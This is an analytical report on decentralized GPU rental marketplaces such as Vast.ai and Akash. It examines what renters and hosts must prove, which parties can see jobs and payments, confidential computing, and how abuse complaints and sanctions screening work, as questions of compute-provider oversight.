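# Decentralized GPU marketplaces and their identity checks

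## How GPU marketplaces work and who could check a customer

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and developers now train and run most AI models on them or on similar chips. A GPU marketplace matches owners of GPUs with people who want to rent them. Hosts are the people or firms that own or run the machines, though some platforms call them providers, suppliers or node operators. Renters pay to run jobs on those machines. The operator is the company or foundation behind the marketplace's website, accounts or software.

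Vast.ai, Akash, io.net and Render are among the better-known marketplaces. Hosts on Vast.ai range from individuals with one gaming PC to professional data centers, and the company claims that renters pay a third to a fifth of ordinary cloud prices. Some saving is plausible. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a proposal for a network of home machines, points out that the owner of an idle GPU has already paid for it, so lending it out costs little more than the electricity.

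An ordinary cloud company such as Amazon Web Services bills its customers itself, controls the machines they use and can switch those machines off. A marketplace divides these functions among several parties, so one party may know the renter's name while another can see the renter's computing job, and nothing requires them to share that information. This affects identity checks, meaning any steps that tie an account to a real person or company (the formal version is know-your-customer, or KYC).

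### One rental from start to finish

Vast.ai is a useful example because it documents its rental process in detail, though its help pages are undated. A host opens a separate hosting account and accepts a hosting agreement. The host then installs Ubuntu Linux, GPU drivers and Vast.ai's management software, and opens ports on the router so that renters can reach the machine. Next, the host publishes an offer, which might cover four A100s (data-center GPUs made by NVIDIA) at $2.00 per GPU per hour until March 31. A renter who takes two of them in January keeps that price until the end of March, even if the host later changes the offer. Another renter may take the other two on different terms, so two strangers' jobs can run on the same machine at the same time.

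Vast.ai marks some machines as "verified". According to the company's *Understanding Verification*, software assesses a machine's uptime, hardware, network and deep-learning benchmark score, along with the demand for machines of that kind. Vast.ai doesn't describe any check of the owner as part of this process. For the data-center partners at the top of its range, the company says in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that it documents their ownership, identity and source of funds.

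According to Vast.ai's help page *Billing*, renters buy credits in advance, either by card through the payment company Stripe or in cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com. Vast.ai never sees the card numbers, which go directly to Stripe. The bank behind a card normally knows who its customer is. Cryptocurrency comes from a wallet, the set of cryptographic keys that control funds on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common), and a wallet need not have a name attached. If the renter bought the coins on an exchange, the exchange may hold a name and bank details, depending on the rules it works under. A saved card also keeps the renter linked to a payer for longer, because Vast.ai charges it again when the balance runs out. A renter who paid in cryptocurrency and saved no card eventually loses the rented machine and the data on it.

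Once the account has credit, the renter picks an offer and the job starts, nearly always in a container. A container is a packaged program with its own file system, and it shares the host's operating system with whatever else runs there. The renter connects over an encrypted link and learns little about the host. In *Vast.ai*, a review for the ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that the site generally gave a machine's location but not its provider's name. Their test machine was in Czechia, and they had to look up its internet address to guess which organization ran it. Hosts likewise know little about renters, and Vast.ai gives them no established way to send a renter a message.

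Vast.ai bills by the second while the container runs and charges for storage as long as the container exists. The host receives the earnings through a service such as PayPal, Wise or Stripe, and waits two weeks for the first payout. Payouts tend to create records on hosts, but more on some than on others. QuickPod, a small marketplace, says in *Payouts & Taxes* that it sends a tax form to hosts in the United States who earned $600 or more in the year, and no tax documents to hosts who live and keep their machines abroad. Neither the payout nor the tax form identifies a renter.

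### What each party can see

At least five parties are involved in a rental closely enough to check something about the customer. The table shows what each can usually check when the job runs in an ordinary container.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Account details, login addresses, payments received, which GPUs an account rented and for how long | Code and data inside the container |
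| Payment processor | The card or wallet that paid, the amount and the date | What the renter ran |
| Crypto exchange | Its own customer's records and the address to which it sent coins | That the coins paid for GPUs, unless someone links the address to the marketplace |
| Host | Files, memory, network traffic and power use on the machine | The renter's name and means of payment |
| Data center or internet provider behind the host | The host's contract, electricity use, the volume and destinations of traffic | The renter's identity and the contents of encrypted traffic |

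The host can see the most because it administers the system on which the container runs. Containers isolate renters from one another but not from the administrator. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* why ordinary encryption doesn't solve this problem. A renter can encrypt data on the disk and on the way to the machine, but the processor has to work on decrypted data, and at that moment a malicious host could read the memory, copy its contents or tamper with the job. The design in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* likewise assumes that the owner of an ordinary outside machine can read the prompts that users send to a model there. It therefore sends jobs to such machines only with the requester's explicit consent, and keeps sensitive jobs on devices that the requester trusts or on the operator's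 own.

Marketplaces protect renters' data from hosts mainly through advice, incentives and contracts. Vast.ai concedes in its *Security FAQ* that this protection "varies significantly", and tells renters with sensitive work to choose certified data centers, encrypt stored data and keep passwords and keys off rented machines. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, it adds that hosts have "limited incentive" to look, since a good standing takes time to earn and valuable data takes effort to find. This argument is reasonable for hosts who might browse idly, but much weaker for a host who wants a particular renter's model. The *Supplier Hosting Agreement* of TensorDock, another marketplace, forbids suppliers from accessing customer data, but the company can enforce this only if it learns of a breach. Read plainly, the clause also discourages suppliers from checking jobs for abuse, although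 they are the only party able to inspect them.

What can the operator work out without looking inside? Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied this for conventional cloud companies and sorted the available information by depth. Customer details and billing records lie at the surface. Below them come measurements of a whole cluster, such as power use and traffic between machines, then measurements of single machines, such as how hard each GPU is working, and finally the code and data themselves, which cloud companies typically cannot inspect or retain. Billing records turn out to be surprisingly useful. They are very hard for a customer to alter, while a customer can falsify much of the personal information, and they put a ceiling on the computation a job could have used:

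maximum operations = number of GPUs × peak operations per second of each × seconds rented

Eight GPUs that each peak at 10^15 operations per second can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 operations in a thirty-day rental. The real total is lower because no job keeps the chips at their peak throughout.

Identifying what kind of job a customer ran is harder. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used measurements from individual machines to distinguish AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that researchers in such studies mostly ran the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a real data center offers, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. The task is harder still in a marketplace, because large training runs have a recognizable pattern of communication among many machines, and a host with one machine sees only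 that machine's share of it. The marketplace operator sees every machine an account has rented but may have none of the measurements.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps a job encrypted while it runs, to prevent the host from reading it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. Recent systems also protect the connection to the GPU, the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs, so the protection covers prompts, outputs and the model's weights. The hardware also produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. A remote party can check that measurement against the manufacturer's keys before sending anything secret,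 a step called attestation.

Manifold Labs rents out other people's machines through its Targon platform. Patidar and colleagues, who work at Manifold Labs and Intel, describe the hosts as "anonymous and unverified" by design. The company prepares a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software), encrypts its disk with a new key and gives it to the host, who cannot unlock the disk. When the virtual machine starts, a small program inside it collects a fingerprint of everything loaded so far and sends it to an Intel service for verification. The virtual machine receives the disk key only if the fingerprint matches the one the company recorded beforehand. The system then ties the virtual machine to the host's internet address and repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes, using a new random number each time so that the host cannot replay an old answer. It removes machines from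 the pool if they fail.

None of this is available on a typical gaming PC, because it requires both specific server processors and data-center GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, gaps that the next generation closes. Patidar and colleagues list the H100 as suitable hardware and say their system protects GPU memory, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

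Physical access is a more basic difficulty. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers disclosed two practical attacks in 2025 that extract secrets from protected memory. Both require someone to install a device inside the machine. Guarded data centers resist such attacks better because they keep strangers out, whereas a marketplace host already has access to the hardware. Patidar and colleagues assume a host with full physical control, but they exclude attacks that fall outside the chipmakers' own threat models. The protection is therefore least certain against physical attacks by the host, and the host's physical access is the main difference between a marketplace and a cloud.

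The operator, Manifold Labs, also keeps its role in building the virtual machine and deciding where jobs run. Patidar and colleagues list the parts of the system that a renter must trust and those that a renter need not trust, but Manifold Labs is on neither list. They leave to future work a way for renters to verify the protection independently.

This is still a large improvement on a bare container for a renter with a valuable model. The effect on oversight is mixed. Encryption stops the host from seeing the job itself, but the host can still see its power use, traffic volume and hours, and the operator still has its account and billing records. Heim and colleagues hope that the same hardware could one day let customers prove facts about a job, such as the kind of training data it used, without revealing the data, but in 2024 they considered this still to be developed.

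### Three designs under one name

These services are all called decentralized, but the term covers at least three arrangements that differ in who can refuse a renter.

The simplest marketplace is one company with many hosts. Vast.ai tells prospective hosts in *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* that they supply the hardware and the company handles scheduling, billing, support and finding customers. Little is dispersed except ownership of the machines. Every renter has an account with Vast.ai, so a single company could ask for a renter's name or close the account.

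Akash records rental deals on a blockchain. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a renter posts a request stating the resources needed and a maximum price, and hosts have about five minutes to bid. When the renter accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease, and the renter sends the detailed configuration directly to the host, off the ledger. The renter pays from an escrow account funded in advance with credits pegged to the dollar. Hosts charge by the block, and the network adds a block roughly every six seconds, so a price of 0.01 credits per block comes to about $6 an hour. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that the network uses escrow because a separate transfer at every block would strain the system, and that hosts must put down a deposit with each bid so that bidding is not free.

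No step in that sequence requires a company to approve the renter. A host can decline to bid or later close a lease, but its decision doesn't bind other hosts. Hosts on Akash can carry "audited attributes", which help renters choose among hosts but give hosts no information about renters. Customers who buy credits by card through Akash's web console do have a company-like point of contact.

Targon is an example of the remaining arrangement, a token network that a company or foundation runs. Hosting is permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without being approved by name. Participants called validators confirm that each host's machine passes attestation and report the machine's contribution to a blockchain, which averages their reports and distributes the rewards. But a Manifold Labs service gives the validators the size of the reward pool and the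 target prices, and every job goes through the company's scheduler. The company could therefore screen renters even though it does not know its hosts. Other marketplaces are harder to classify. In *Clore*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel compare the Clore marketplace, made up of hobbyists and small crypto miners, to Akash. They note that it is built around its own token and encourages renters to pay in crypto, but these features do not determine who could turn a renter away.

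### Oversight and four questions

Provider-level oversight is the ability of whoever supplies compute to identify a customer, notice a large or harmful job, report it and stop it. It matters to AI policy because governments otherwise depend heavily on what AI developers report about themselves. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can secure the models in their care, keep records, verify what customers claim and cut off those who break the rules, and that the burden would be small because few customers need tens of thousands of AI chips. Their argument assumes that the provider both knows the customer and controls the machines, but marketplaces split these roles between different parties. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, add that newer training methods need far less communication between machines, so a developer could more easily divide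 one run among several suppliers, each of which would see a modest job. They judged that work on KYC and workload monitoring was not advancing fast enough to meet the risk, though they also expect the largest companies to keep leading and controls on chips to stay relevant. How much this matters for marketplaces depends on how much computing power a renter could gather there. Most marketplace customers are presumably far below the scale that Heim and colleagues were considering.

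We compare the platforms on four questions. The first is who may rent, including whether a customer needs only an email address or a wallet or must show an identity document, and whether that changes with the size of the order. The second is who may host. We treat this separately because a platform can check its hosts closely and its renters hardly at all, or the reverse, and because the host can read the renter's job.

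Sanctions screening means comparing customers, locations or wallets with official lists of barred parties and places. A platform that blocks connections from a country may not check names against a list, and vice versa. Legal duties vary with where the operator and the customer are. Platforms may also differ in how they handle abuse, including who receives complaints, who can stop the container, what records remain, and whether a ban applies beyond a single host.

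A platform's terms may forbid something that nobody checks at signup, and outside testers may encounter a practice that the terms do not mention. A company's statements can also differ from each other. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* says Vast.ai's verified hosts are "manually tested for reliability", while *Understanding Verification* describes the process as fully automated. Vast.ai dates neither statement, and both address a machine's reliability without establishing who owns it.

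## Vast.ai, a marketplace run by one company

Vast.ai Inc. gives an address on Sunset Boulevard in Los Angeles in its undated *Data Processing Agreement*, a contract on handling personal data covered by European privacy law. The company asks very little of most renters and much more of some hosts.

### What a renter must provide

A new renter creates an account, confirms an email address, and buys at least $5 of credit. Vast.ai's instructions for these steps don't mention a passport or a company registration. Confirming an email address proves only that someone controls the mailbox. The address itself may identify that person if it belongs to a university or company, but a free address may not.

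The June 18 version of Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) has a much longer list of personal details. The company may collect a user's name, postal address, telephone number, date of birth, gender and hometown, as well as the public profile of anyone who signs in through a social network. Users can decline to provide any of this, but they may then be unable to use some features.

Much of the policy looks like standard text for a consumer website. It covers polls and contests, and it has a placeholder where the link to the data processing agreement should be. The main text sets a minimum age of 13, while the addendum for Europe states that the company receives no data from anyone under 18. The policy is therefore better evidence of what Vast.ai reserves the right to collect than of what it collects. The *Data Processing Agreement* lists only contact details, such as telephone numbers and email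 addresses, and tracking identifiers.

Vast.ai's invoices may not include the customer's name. According to *Billing*, an invoice shows only the account's email address unless the customer adds personal or business details.

An account may also represent more than one person. *Vast.ai Documentation*, the index to the company's help pages, lists teams whose members share resources and subaccounts under a parent account. Customers can also transfer credit to one another, so one person may pay for a job that another runs. Vast.ai records these transfers in the transaction history, so it can link the accounts.

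### What card and cryptocurrency payments reveal

Card numbers go straight to Stripe, although Vast.ai's privacy policy lists card numbers and expiration dates among the information the company may collect. *Billing* is probably more reliable on this point because it describes the actual payment system and explains how to confirm in the website's code where the numbers go.

An investigator who started with a Vast.ai account might therefore need records from Stripe, and then from the bank, to find a name. The name would be the cardholder's, who could be the user's employer, a relative or a victim of card theft. The privacy policy allows Vast.ai to use payment information to look for fraudulent transactions, but checking that a payment is legitimate may not identify who is using the GPUs.

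Vast.ai has changed the companies that handle its cryptocurrency payments. *Billing Help*, a page it updated on February 20, 2025, named Coinbase and Crypto.com. BitPay has since replaced Coinbase, and the undated *Billing* page labels Coinbase Commerce, Coinbase's service for merchants, as "legacy". These firms pass payments from the renter's wallet to Vast.ai. The payment firm can see the transaction and any information it has asked the payer for, while Vast.ai needs to know only that money has arrived for a particular account. Vast.ai doesn't explain on its *Billing* page what BitPay or Crypto.com ask of payers, so readers can't tell from that page whether either firm would know a renter's name.

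Vast.ai encourages renters who prefer cryptocurrency to save a card as a backup, which would add a bank to the payment trail. It also lets accounts with a spending history run a negative balance for a short time, with a higher limit for those that spend more per day. The company thus trusts customers based on their payment record, where another might rely on an identity document. This makes sense for a company worried about unpaid bills, but a customer who pays reliably could still be anonymous.

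### When Vast.ai asks for more

*Billing* doesn't give a spending level or number of GPUs at which renters must prove who they are. Large customers may still talk to staff, because Vast.ai supplies clusters (groups of machines linked to work on one job) on request and offers consultations to customers with compliance requirements. Staff could then ask who a customer is and what the machines are for, but the company's published pages don't make clear whether they do.

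The privacy policy provides for an identity check in one situation. Under the European addendum, a person who asks to see, correct or delete personal data may have to supply further information to verify their identity. A European renter could therefore be asked to verify their identity when requesting a copy of their records, without having been asked when they rented the machine.

Vast.ai can also check customers after signup. The policy permits it to compare accounts to find people who use several IDs or aliases, and the company keeps a history of changed account details to investigate suspected fraud. The European addendum also mentions monitoring for suspicious transactions. These measures could catch a banned customer who returns under another email address. But Vast.ai doesn't disclose how often it uses them or what triggers a closer look, so it's unclear whether the checks are routine.

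### What hosts must prove

In *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, Vast.ai tells every prospective host, whether a data center or the owner of a single workstation, to create an account and "complete identity verification". The company doesn't explain there whether this involves a government document, a telephone number or something else. Its more detailed hosting instructions omit the step, going from opening an account to accepting the hosting agreement. The payout company might do the checking.

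Some hosts do have to document their identity to get paid. Vast.ai explains in its *Guide to Taxes* that American hosts paid through Stripe must keep their name, address and taxpayer number up to date with Stripe, which issues any tax form itself. PayPal also sends forms directly to its users. For American hosts who choose Wise, Vast.ai has to collect the tax information itself on a W-9, the standard US form for a person's or company's name, address and taxpayer number. It provides no tax documents to hosts abroad. Vast.ai may therefore hold taxpayer numbers for American hosts paid through Wise but not for those who chose another payout service, which would have the numbers instead.

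The "verified" label doesn't help with any of this, because it rates the machine and not the owner. *How to Self Test* describes a program that simulates real work on a new machine and checks its performance and configuration. The scoring that follows ranks newer data-center chips above gaming cards, and eight GPUs of one type well above a single one, according to *Understanding Verification*. A fixed internet address and support for virtual machines also help. Vast.ai typically favors machines available at least 99.99 percent of the time, which allows less than 53 minutes of downtime a year.

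The score also reflects demand, so a good machine of an unpopular type may have to wait for the "verified" label. Vast.ai says in *Verification Stages* that "unverified" means only that testing isn't complete and is not a judgment of quality.

The "secure cloud" label is different. It marks offers from data centers, and according to *Datacenter Status* a registered business must own the equipment and its owners must undergo identity verification. The application calls for:

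- a government-issued ID, such as a passport, for each owner
- a recent business record, such as a certificate of good standing
- the data center's name, address and certificates
- a contract or invoice that links the business to the data center

The business must also sign a separate hosting agreement and normally have at least five GPU servers to offer. These steps amount to a real KYC check because they connect an account to named people, a legal entity and a building.

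Vast.ai is less consistent about certificates. *Datacenter Status* requires one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An apparently earlier copy of the page also accepted compliance with American rules on health data or federal computer systems, or a reliability rating from the Uptime Institute. *Become a Certified Data Center*, however, calls ISO 27001 and similar certificates helpful but "not strictly required". The current pages are undated, so a renter can't tell which rule is newer. Both current pages require owners to verify their identity.

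Vast.ai says in *For Neoclouds*, a page for specialist GPU cloud companies, that less than 10 percent of its hosts are certified. Elsewhere it mentions "hundreds" of hosts, which would mean fewer than a hundred certified ones. Their share of the GPUs is probably higher, since each needs about five servers to qualify and many uncertified hosts may own just one. Vast.ai applies the label to the whole account, and machines the host adds later get it automatically, so the label is stronger evidence about the owner than about the location of any particular server.

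Vast.ai doesn't routinely give renters the owner's name, but in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* it offers to supply a data center's ISO certificates to a customer's compliance team. These certificates normally name the organization that holds them, so a corporate customer who asks may learn more than someone browsing the site.

### An outside test of the service

Nanos and colleagues gave Vast.ai a Bronze rating in ClusterMAX 2.0, their comparison of providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Bronze is the lowest rating they still directly recommend, and they associate it with inconsistent support or gaps in networking. The review is mostly about service quality, but it is also relevant to who can see what.

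The Czech machine used by Nanos and colleagues worked, and an address lookup suggested that its undisclosed host was E-Infra or Zoner Cloud. Vast.ai gives each data center an ID number, so renters can recognize one they have used before without learning who runs it. Nanos and colleagues wanted more information about the companies behind the machines, but they credited Vast.ai with going further than a typical aggregator because many of its data centers reportedly have ISO 27001 certificates.

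The reviewers found that Vast.ai was built almost entirely around containers. It steered them toward Jupyter notebooks, which let people write and run code in a browser, while ordinary remote login took some manual setup. Inside a container, they couldn't use Slurm or Kubernetes in the standard way to spread work over many machines. Clusters were available only on request, and the reviewers did not get to try one. They concluded that the platform mainly suits individual developers and hobbyists.

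The testers encountered only containers on Vast.ai, but *Vast.ai Documentation* now also lists guides to full virtual machines, clusters and training across several machines. The sources also differ on SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls. Nanos and colleagues understood Vast.ai to claim that it already complied, but the company's undated compliance page describes the audit as unfinished and gives the fourth quarter, without a year, as the expected completion date.

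The review is weaker evidence about identity checks because Nanos and colleagues list the ways to pay but don't report whether anyone asked them for documents. Their sample of one working machine and no cluster is also small for a marketplace with thousands of listings.

### Sanctions and prohibited uses

Vast.ai sets its rules for renters in its Terms of Service and its rules for hosts in the hosting agreements. Under its privacy policy, the company may use personal information to detect criminal activity and enforce its terms, and may keep some of that information for the same purposes after a customer closes an account.

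The privacy policy requires users to follow US federal law and bars anyone whose use of the website would be unlawful where they live. It has no specific sanctions clause, and it doesn't name barred countries or describe checking users against official lists. As an American company, Vast.ai must comply with US sanctions even without such a clause.

Vast.ai could screen users by comparing the countries of their login addresses with a list of barred places. *Vast.ai Documentation* describes a function that returns the history of internet addresses from which an account has connected, and according to the privacy policy, such an address can indicate a user's location and internet provider. The location is approximate at best, since the address shows where the connection enters the internet and doesn't identify the person using the account.

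Vast.ai cannot reliably check a renter against a list of barred people if it has only the renter's email address. It would then have to rely on checks by Stripe, BitPay or Crypto.com, or on questions it asked the renter later. It can screen the owners of its certified data centers much more reliably because it holds their identity documents.

### How an abuse complaint travels

If a renter uses a container to send spam or probe other people's computers for weaknesses, the traffic leaves through the host's internet connection, and the target sees the host's address. Anyone who complains will usually look up that address in a public registry and write to the internet provider or data center responsible for it. The provider then contacts its customer, the host. At this point, the host may be the only one handling the complaint who knows that Vast.ai is involved.

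The host has to work out which job caused the trouble. Two renters using GPUs in the same machine may share an IP address, so a complaint that gives only an address and a time may not show which of them was responsible. The host can examine processes and network connections to tell the jobs apart, but it needs Vast.ai to link a job to an account or to reach the renter.

Hosts also have a reason to hesitate before stopping a suspicious job. Vast.ai expects them to keep a machine running until every rental contract on it has ended. Its software lowers a machine's reliability score when it goes offline, and a host who disconnects for an afternoon will miss the 99.99 percent target for the year. *Understanding Verification* doesn't mention an exception for a host who stops a job because of a complaint. Staff may well make one in practice, and a threat from an internet provider to cut off the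 connection would probably worry the host more than a lower score. Still, the published incentives reward uninterrupted service, and a host who acts on a suspicion bears the immediate consequences.

*Vast.ai Documentation* describes a function that lists recent reports about a machine, each with a problem, a message and a time. It lists no equivalent function for reports about a renter. To report a renter, a host would have to use ordinary support or the company's Discord server, though certified data centers get a direct channel to the staff.

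Once Vast.ai knows which machine a job ran on and when, it can match the job to an account, look for other jobs from the same account, and exclude the renter from every machine on the marketplace. A host acting alone can't do any of this, so the renter could move to another machine. Vast.ai's software already stops and deletes containers when renters ask, so the company can presumably do so on its own initiative.

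Vast.ai states on its compliance page that it destroys a customer's data as soon as the customer deletes the rented container. This protects ordinary renters from the next user of the disk, but the files behind a complaint may be gone before the complaint arrives. The billing records last longer, and they itemize GPU use, storage, uploads and downloads for each rental because Vast.ai charges for every byte transferred in or out. A sudden increase in outgoing data would show up in the charges, though they wouldn't show where the data went.

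How well this works in practice is hard to judge. On its compliance page, Vast.ai claims a six-year record with "no major incidents", but it doesn't define a major incident or date the claim. Neither that page nor the privacy policy gives the number of complaints, account closures or government requests. Such a record could reflect good handling, little serious abuse or a narrow definition, and the company's statement alone isn't enough to tell which.

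### Is "no identity check" accurate?

The label is mostly accurate for the first few minutes of a renter's account. It describes the company as a whole poorly, because Vast.ai and its partners hold records that can later identify many customers.

| Account | What Vast.ai may hold | Who else may know a name |
|---|---|---|
| Renter paying by card | Email address, login addresses, rentals, charges, any name the renter entered | Stripe and the card's bank |
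| Renter paying in cryptocurrency | The same, with a cryptocurrency payment in place of a card payment | The payment firm or an exchange, if it identified the payer |
| American host paid through Wise | Name, address and taxpayer number | Wise |
| Other uncertified host | Account and payout records, and whatever "identity verification" collects | The payout company |
| Certified data center | Owners' government IDs, business records, the facility's address | The data center and the business registry |

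Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* gives the company wide freedom to share such records. It may disclose personal information in response to a subpoena, a court order, or merely a "request for cooperation" from a government agency, and it may waive its legal objections. The *Data Processing Agreement* gives more protection to personal data transferred from Europe. It commits the company to review whether a government's demand is lawful, challenge any demand it considers unlawful, and hand over no more than the minimum. The company must also notify the customer of a binding demand where the law allows.

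If a renter paid by card, an investigator could often trace a rented GPU to a bank customer with two or three requests. A renter who paid in cryptocurrency and gave only an email address is harder to identify. Vast.ai could still disclose when the account was active, which machines it used and where its logins appeared to come from, but the investigator would have to ask the email provider, the internet provider or a cryptocurrency exchange for the renter's name.

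## Akash, where GPU leases are recorded on a blockchain

Vast.ai can close any renter's account because every rental goes through its system. Akash renters can reach hosts through a company's website or by sending transactions directly to a blockchain. Overclock Labs, which created the network, can set conditions for using its own website, but the blockchain software accepts any correctly signed and funded request, whoever sends it.

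Akash uses two tokens. AKT trades on the open market, and holders use it to pay transaction fees and vote on changes to the network. ACT, a credit pegged to the dollar, is used to pay for computing. Renters with their own wallets get ACT by destroying AKT of the same value, while Akash's website gets it for customers who pay by card. Most of Akash's help pages are undated, but several reflect website changes that Akash proposed in April 2026, so those pages must be more recent.

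### A lease from request to closure

A renter begins with a deployment file in a format called the Stack Definition Language. The file lists the containers to run, the hardware they need, the most the renter will pay, and any conditions on the host, such as its location. According to Akash Network's lifecycle guide, the renter's wallet then signs a transaction that posts the request on the blockchain and puts a deposit of at least about 5 ACT into escrow. The blockchain assigns the deployment a number and opens an order.

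Hosts then compete for the order in a reverse auction, in which the sellers bid and the price goes down. Their software monitors the chain for new orders, and bids usually arrive within 30 seconds to two minutes. In Akash's example, hosts A, B and C ask for 9,000, 8,500 and 9,200 millionths of an ACT per block. The renter picks B, though renters don't have to take the cheapest offer. B's price is about $5.10 an hour, so the minimum deposit would last just under an hour. The lease in the example runs for 5,000 blocks, about 8.3 hours, and should cost 42.50 ACT. Akash's page gives 4.25 ACT, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

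A host sets the hardware aside when it bids and releases it if the renter chooses someone else. Once the chain has recorded the lease, the renter sends the winning host a manifest, a more detailed version of the deployment file. The host's software downloads the containers and starts them, typically within a minute. The whole process can take less than five minutes, and no one on the host's side has to look at the request.

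A lease ends when the escrow runs out or when either the renter or the host closes it. Akash describes closure by the host as rare. If either party closes the lease, the chain returns any unspent money to the renter.

### What the public record shows

Anyone can read Akash's blockchain. For each lease, it shows the renter's wallet address, the host's address, the hardware, the bids, the agreed price, when the lease began and ended, and whether the money ran out. Nobody can delete these entries. The record doesn't include the renter's name or the data the job used.

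Outsiders can therefore learn more about an Akash lease than about a Vast.ai rental, which only the company and the host can see. An investigator who has a wallet address can list, without a subpoena, every lease that wallet has paid for. But one person can use several wallets, and a lease between two of them looks the same on the blockchain as one between strangers. Akash's own audit procedure, for example, requires a host to rent its own machine from a second wallet, because one address can't be on both sides of a lease.

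Akash's documentation is inconsistent about whether the blockchain record reveals the program. The *Architectural Overview* describes the manifest as a public, signed document on the blockchain. According to Akash Network's lifecycle guide, the renter sends it directly to the host, off the chain, and older Akash documentation also describes a private transfer over an encrypted link. The lifecycle guide is more convincing because it explains that when a renter changes a job, the chain records a new hash, a short fingerprint computed from the deployment file. Anyone who has the file can check it against the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone.

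Renters can replace the container, its settings and its commands during a lease, but they can't change the amount of hardware. The switch interrupts the job for about 10 to 30 seconds. A host may therefore be running a different program from the one they first checked. The host receives the updated manifest and can check again, but someone reading the blockchain can see only that something changed.

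Renters can also divide a deployment into groups, each with its own auction and possibly its own host. The groups share a deployment number, so someone reading the public record could notice that several small leases belong together, even if none of the hosts did.

### Renting by wallet, card or free trial

Akash's main website, the Console, used to serve both customers with their own wallets and customers who paid by card. *Console Split*, an April 2026 proposal that Akash now lists as final, separated the two groups because developers had to build almost every feature twice, new users were confused, and card customers accounted for over 85 percent of spending on the site. That figure excludes renters who never use the Console, so it doesn't measure the share of all Akash leases paid for by card.

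The Console now handles only managed accounts. A customer signs up with an email address or a Google or GitHub login, and the Console's servers sign the blockchain transactions and pay for the deployments. According to Akash's *Quick Start*, a new customer gets $1 of credit for 30 days without giving a card. Trial jobs stop after 24 hours but can be restarted, and the best GPU they can use is the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. Customers who want an RTX 4090 or a data-center chip such as the H100 must add a payment method, and card payments go through Stripe. Renting the better GPUs therefore normally involves a bank that has identified the cardholder, but the guide doesn't mention an identity document for any GPU.

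Akash has repeatedly changed the terms of this trial. Akash's *Billing & Credits*, an older help page, offered $10 in credit with no card or wallet. Akash's *Console* (2025), a redesign completed that November, raised the credit to $100 and required a valid card, which Akash would not charge. The current $1 trial requires no card. Akash asked for a card when the credit was largest, which suggests that the card was meant to protect the credit, not to identify customers.

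Renters with their own wallets now use Console Air, an open-source program with a similar interface. Akash's *Deploy with Console Air* tells them to run it themselves or host their own copy, connect a wallet and sign each transaction. Akash also offers a hosted copy. The *Console Split* proposal describes the program as having "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain." With Akash's command-line tool, a renter can either sign with a local wallet or use a key from a Console account, in which case Akash says the key "is the identity".

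Both consoles lead to the same hosts and the same chain, so the reach of an identity check depends on where it is made. If Overclock Labs required a passport at the Console, the rule would cover Console customers but not wallet users. A rule in the protocol, the shared software that decides which transactions are valid, covers everyone. The protocol already requires every renter to fund an escrow account, for example, and no website can waive this. But its rules for renters concern signatures, deposits and prices, which software can check by itself. Software can't check a name unless a trusted party has first confirmed the name and recorded that on the chain.

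Some people use Akash's hardware without renting it. AkashChat, for example, lets users talk to AI models running on the network. Akash's *Terms of Service* for AkashChat, which are undated, forbid generating malware and harassment, among other uses, and reserve the right to review content and suspend accounts. The operator of such a service can refuse a user without changing the lease, and the public record of the lease wouldn't show the service's users.

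| Way in | What it takes to start | Who could check the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Own wallet, through Console Air or the command line | A funded wallet | Each host, for its own machines |
| Console, free trial | An email address or a Google or GitHub login | Overclock Labs, and each host |
| Console, paid account | The same, plus a payment method | Overclock Labs, Stripe, the card's bank, and each host |
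| AkashChat | Acceptance of the service's terms | The operator of the service |

### What auditors verify about hosts

Anyone can register as a host by publishing an address, prices and a list of attributes, such as GPU models and location. Akash's *Providers & Leases* explains that hosts lock up AKT only while they have active bids or leases, so a host without either has no deposit to lose.

Hosts write their own attributes, so Akash lets other parties vouch for them. Akash's *Trusted Providers* originally proposed that an auditor trusted by both hosts and renters would sign a list of hosts and attributes and publish it on the chain. Anyone with enough public trust could become an auditor without permission. Renters can choose an auditor and name its address in the deployment file, so that only hosts with that auditor's signature can win the lease.

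In practice, a signature could mean very little. According to an undated answer on Akash's old forum, *Provider: How do I get audited attributes?*, anybody could assign any attribute to any provider for any reason. At the time, Akash signed only its own machines. A group called Moultrie Audits later began auditing other hosts. In *From Deploying on Akash to Auditing the Network*, Kuye presented the group's one-click process as an advantage because a host could pass "without ever having to come in contact with Moultrie". That process might be adequate for measuring a computer, but a renter would learn little from it about the computer's owner.

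Akash's current procedure, *Provider Audit*, is stricter and is now the only way to get the official badge. A host needs at least 64 processor cores, 128 GiB of memory, and an internet connection of 500 megabits per second in each direction. The host runs a benchmark that often takes about an hour, then opens a public request on GitHub and keeps the test running until a reviewer has finished. Reviewers compare the results and the live inventory with what the host has published.

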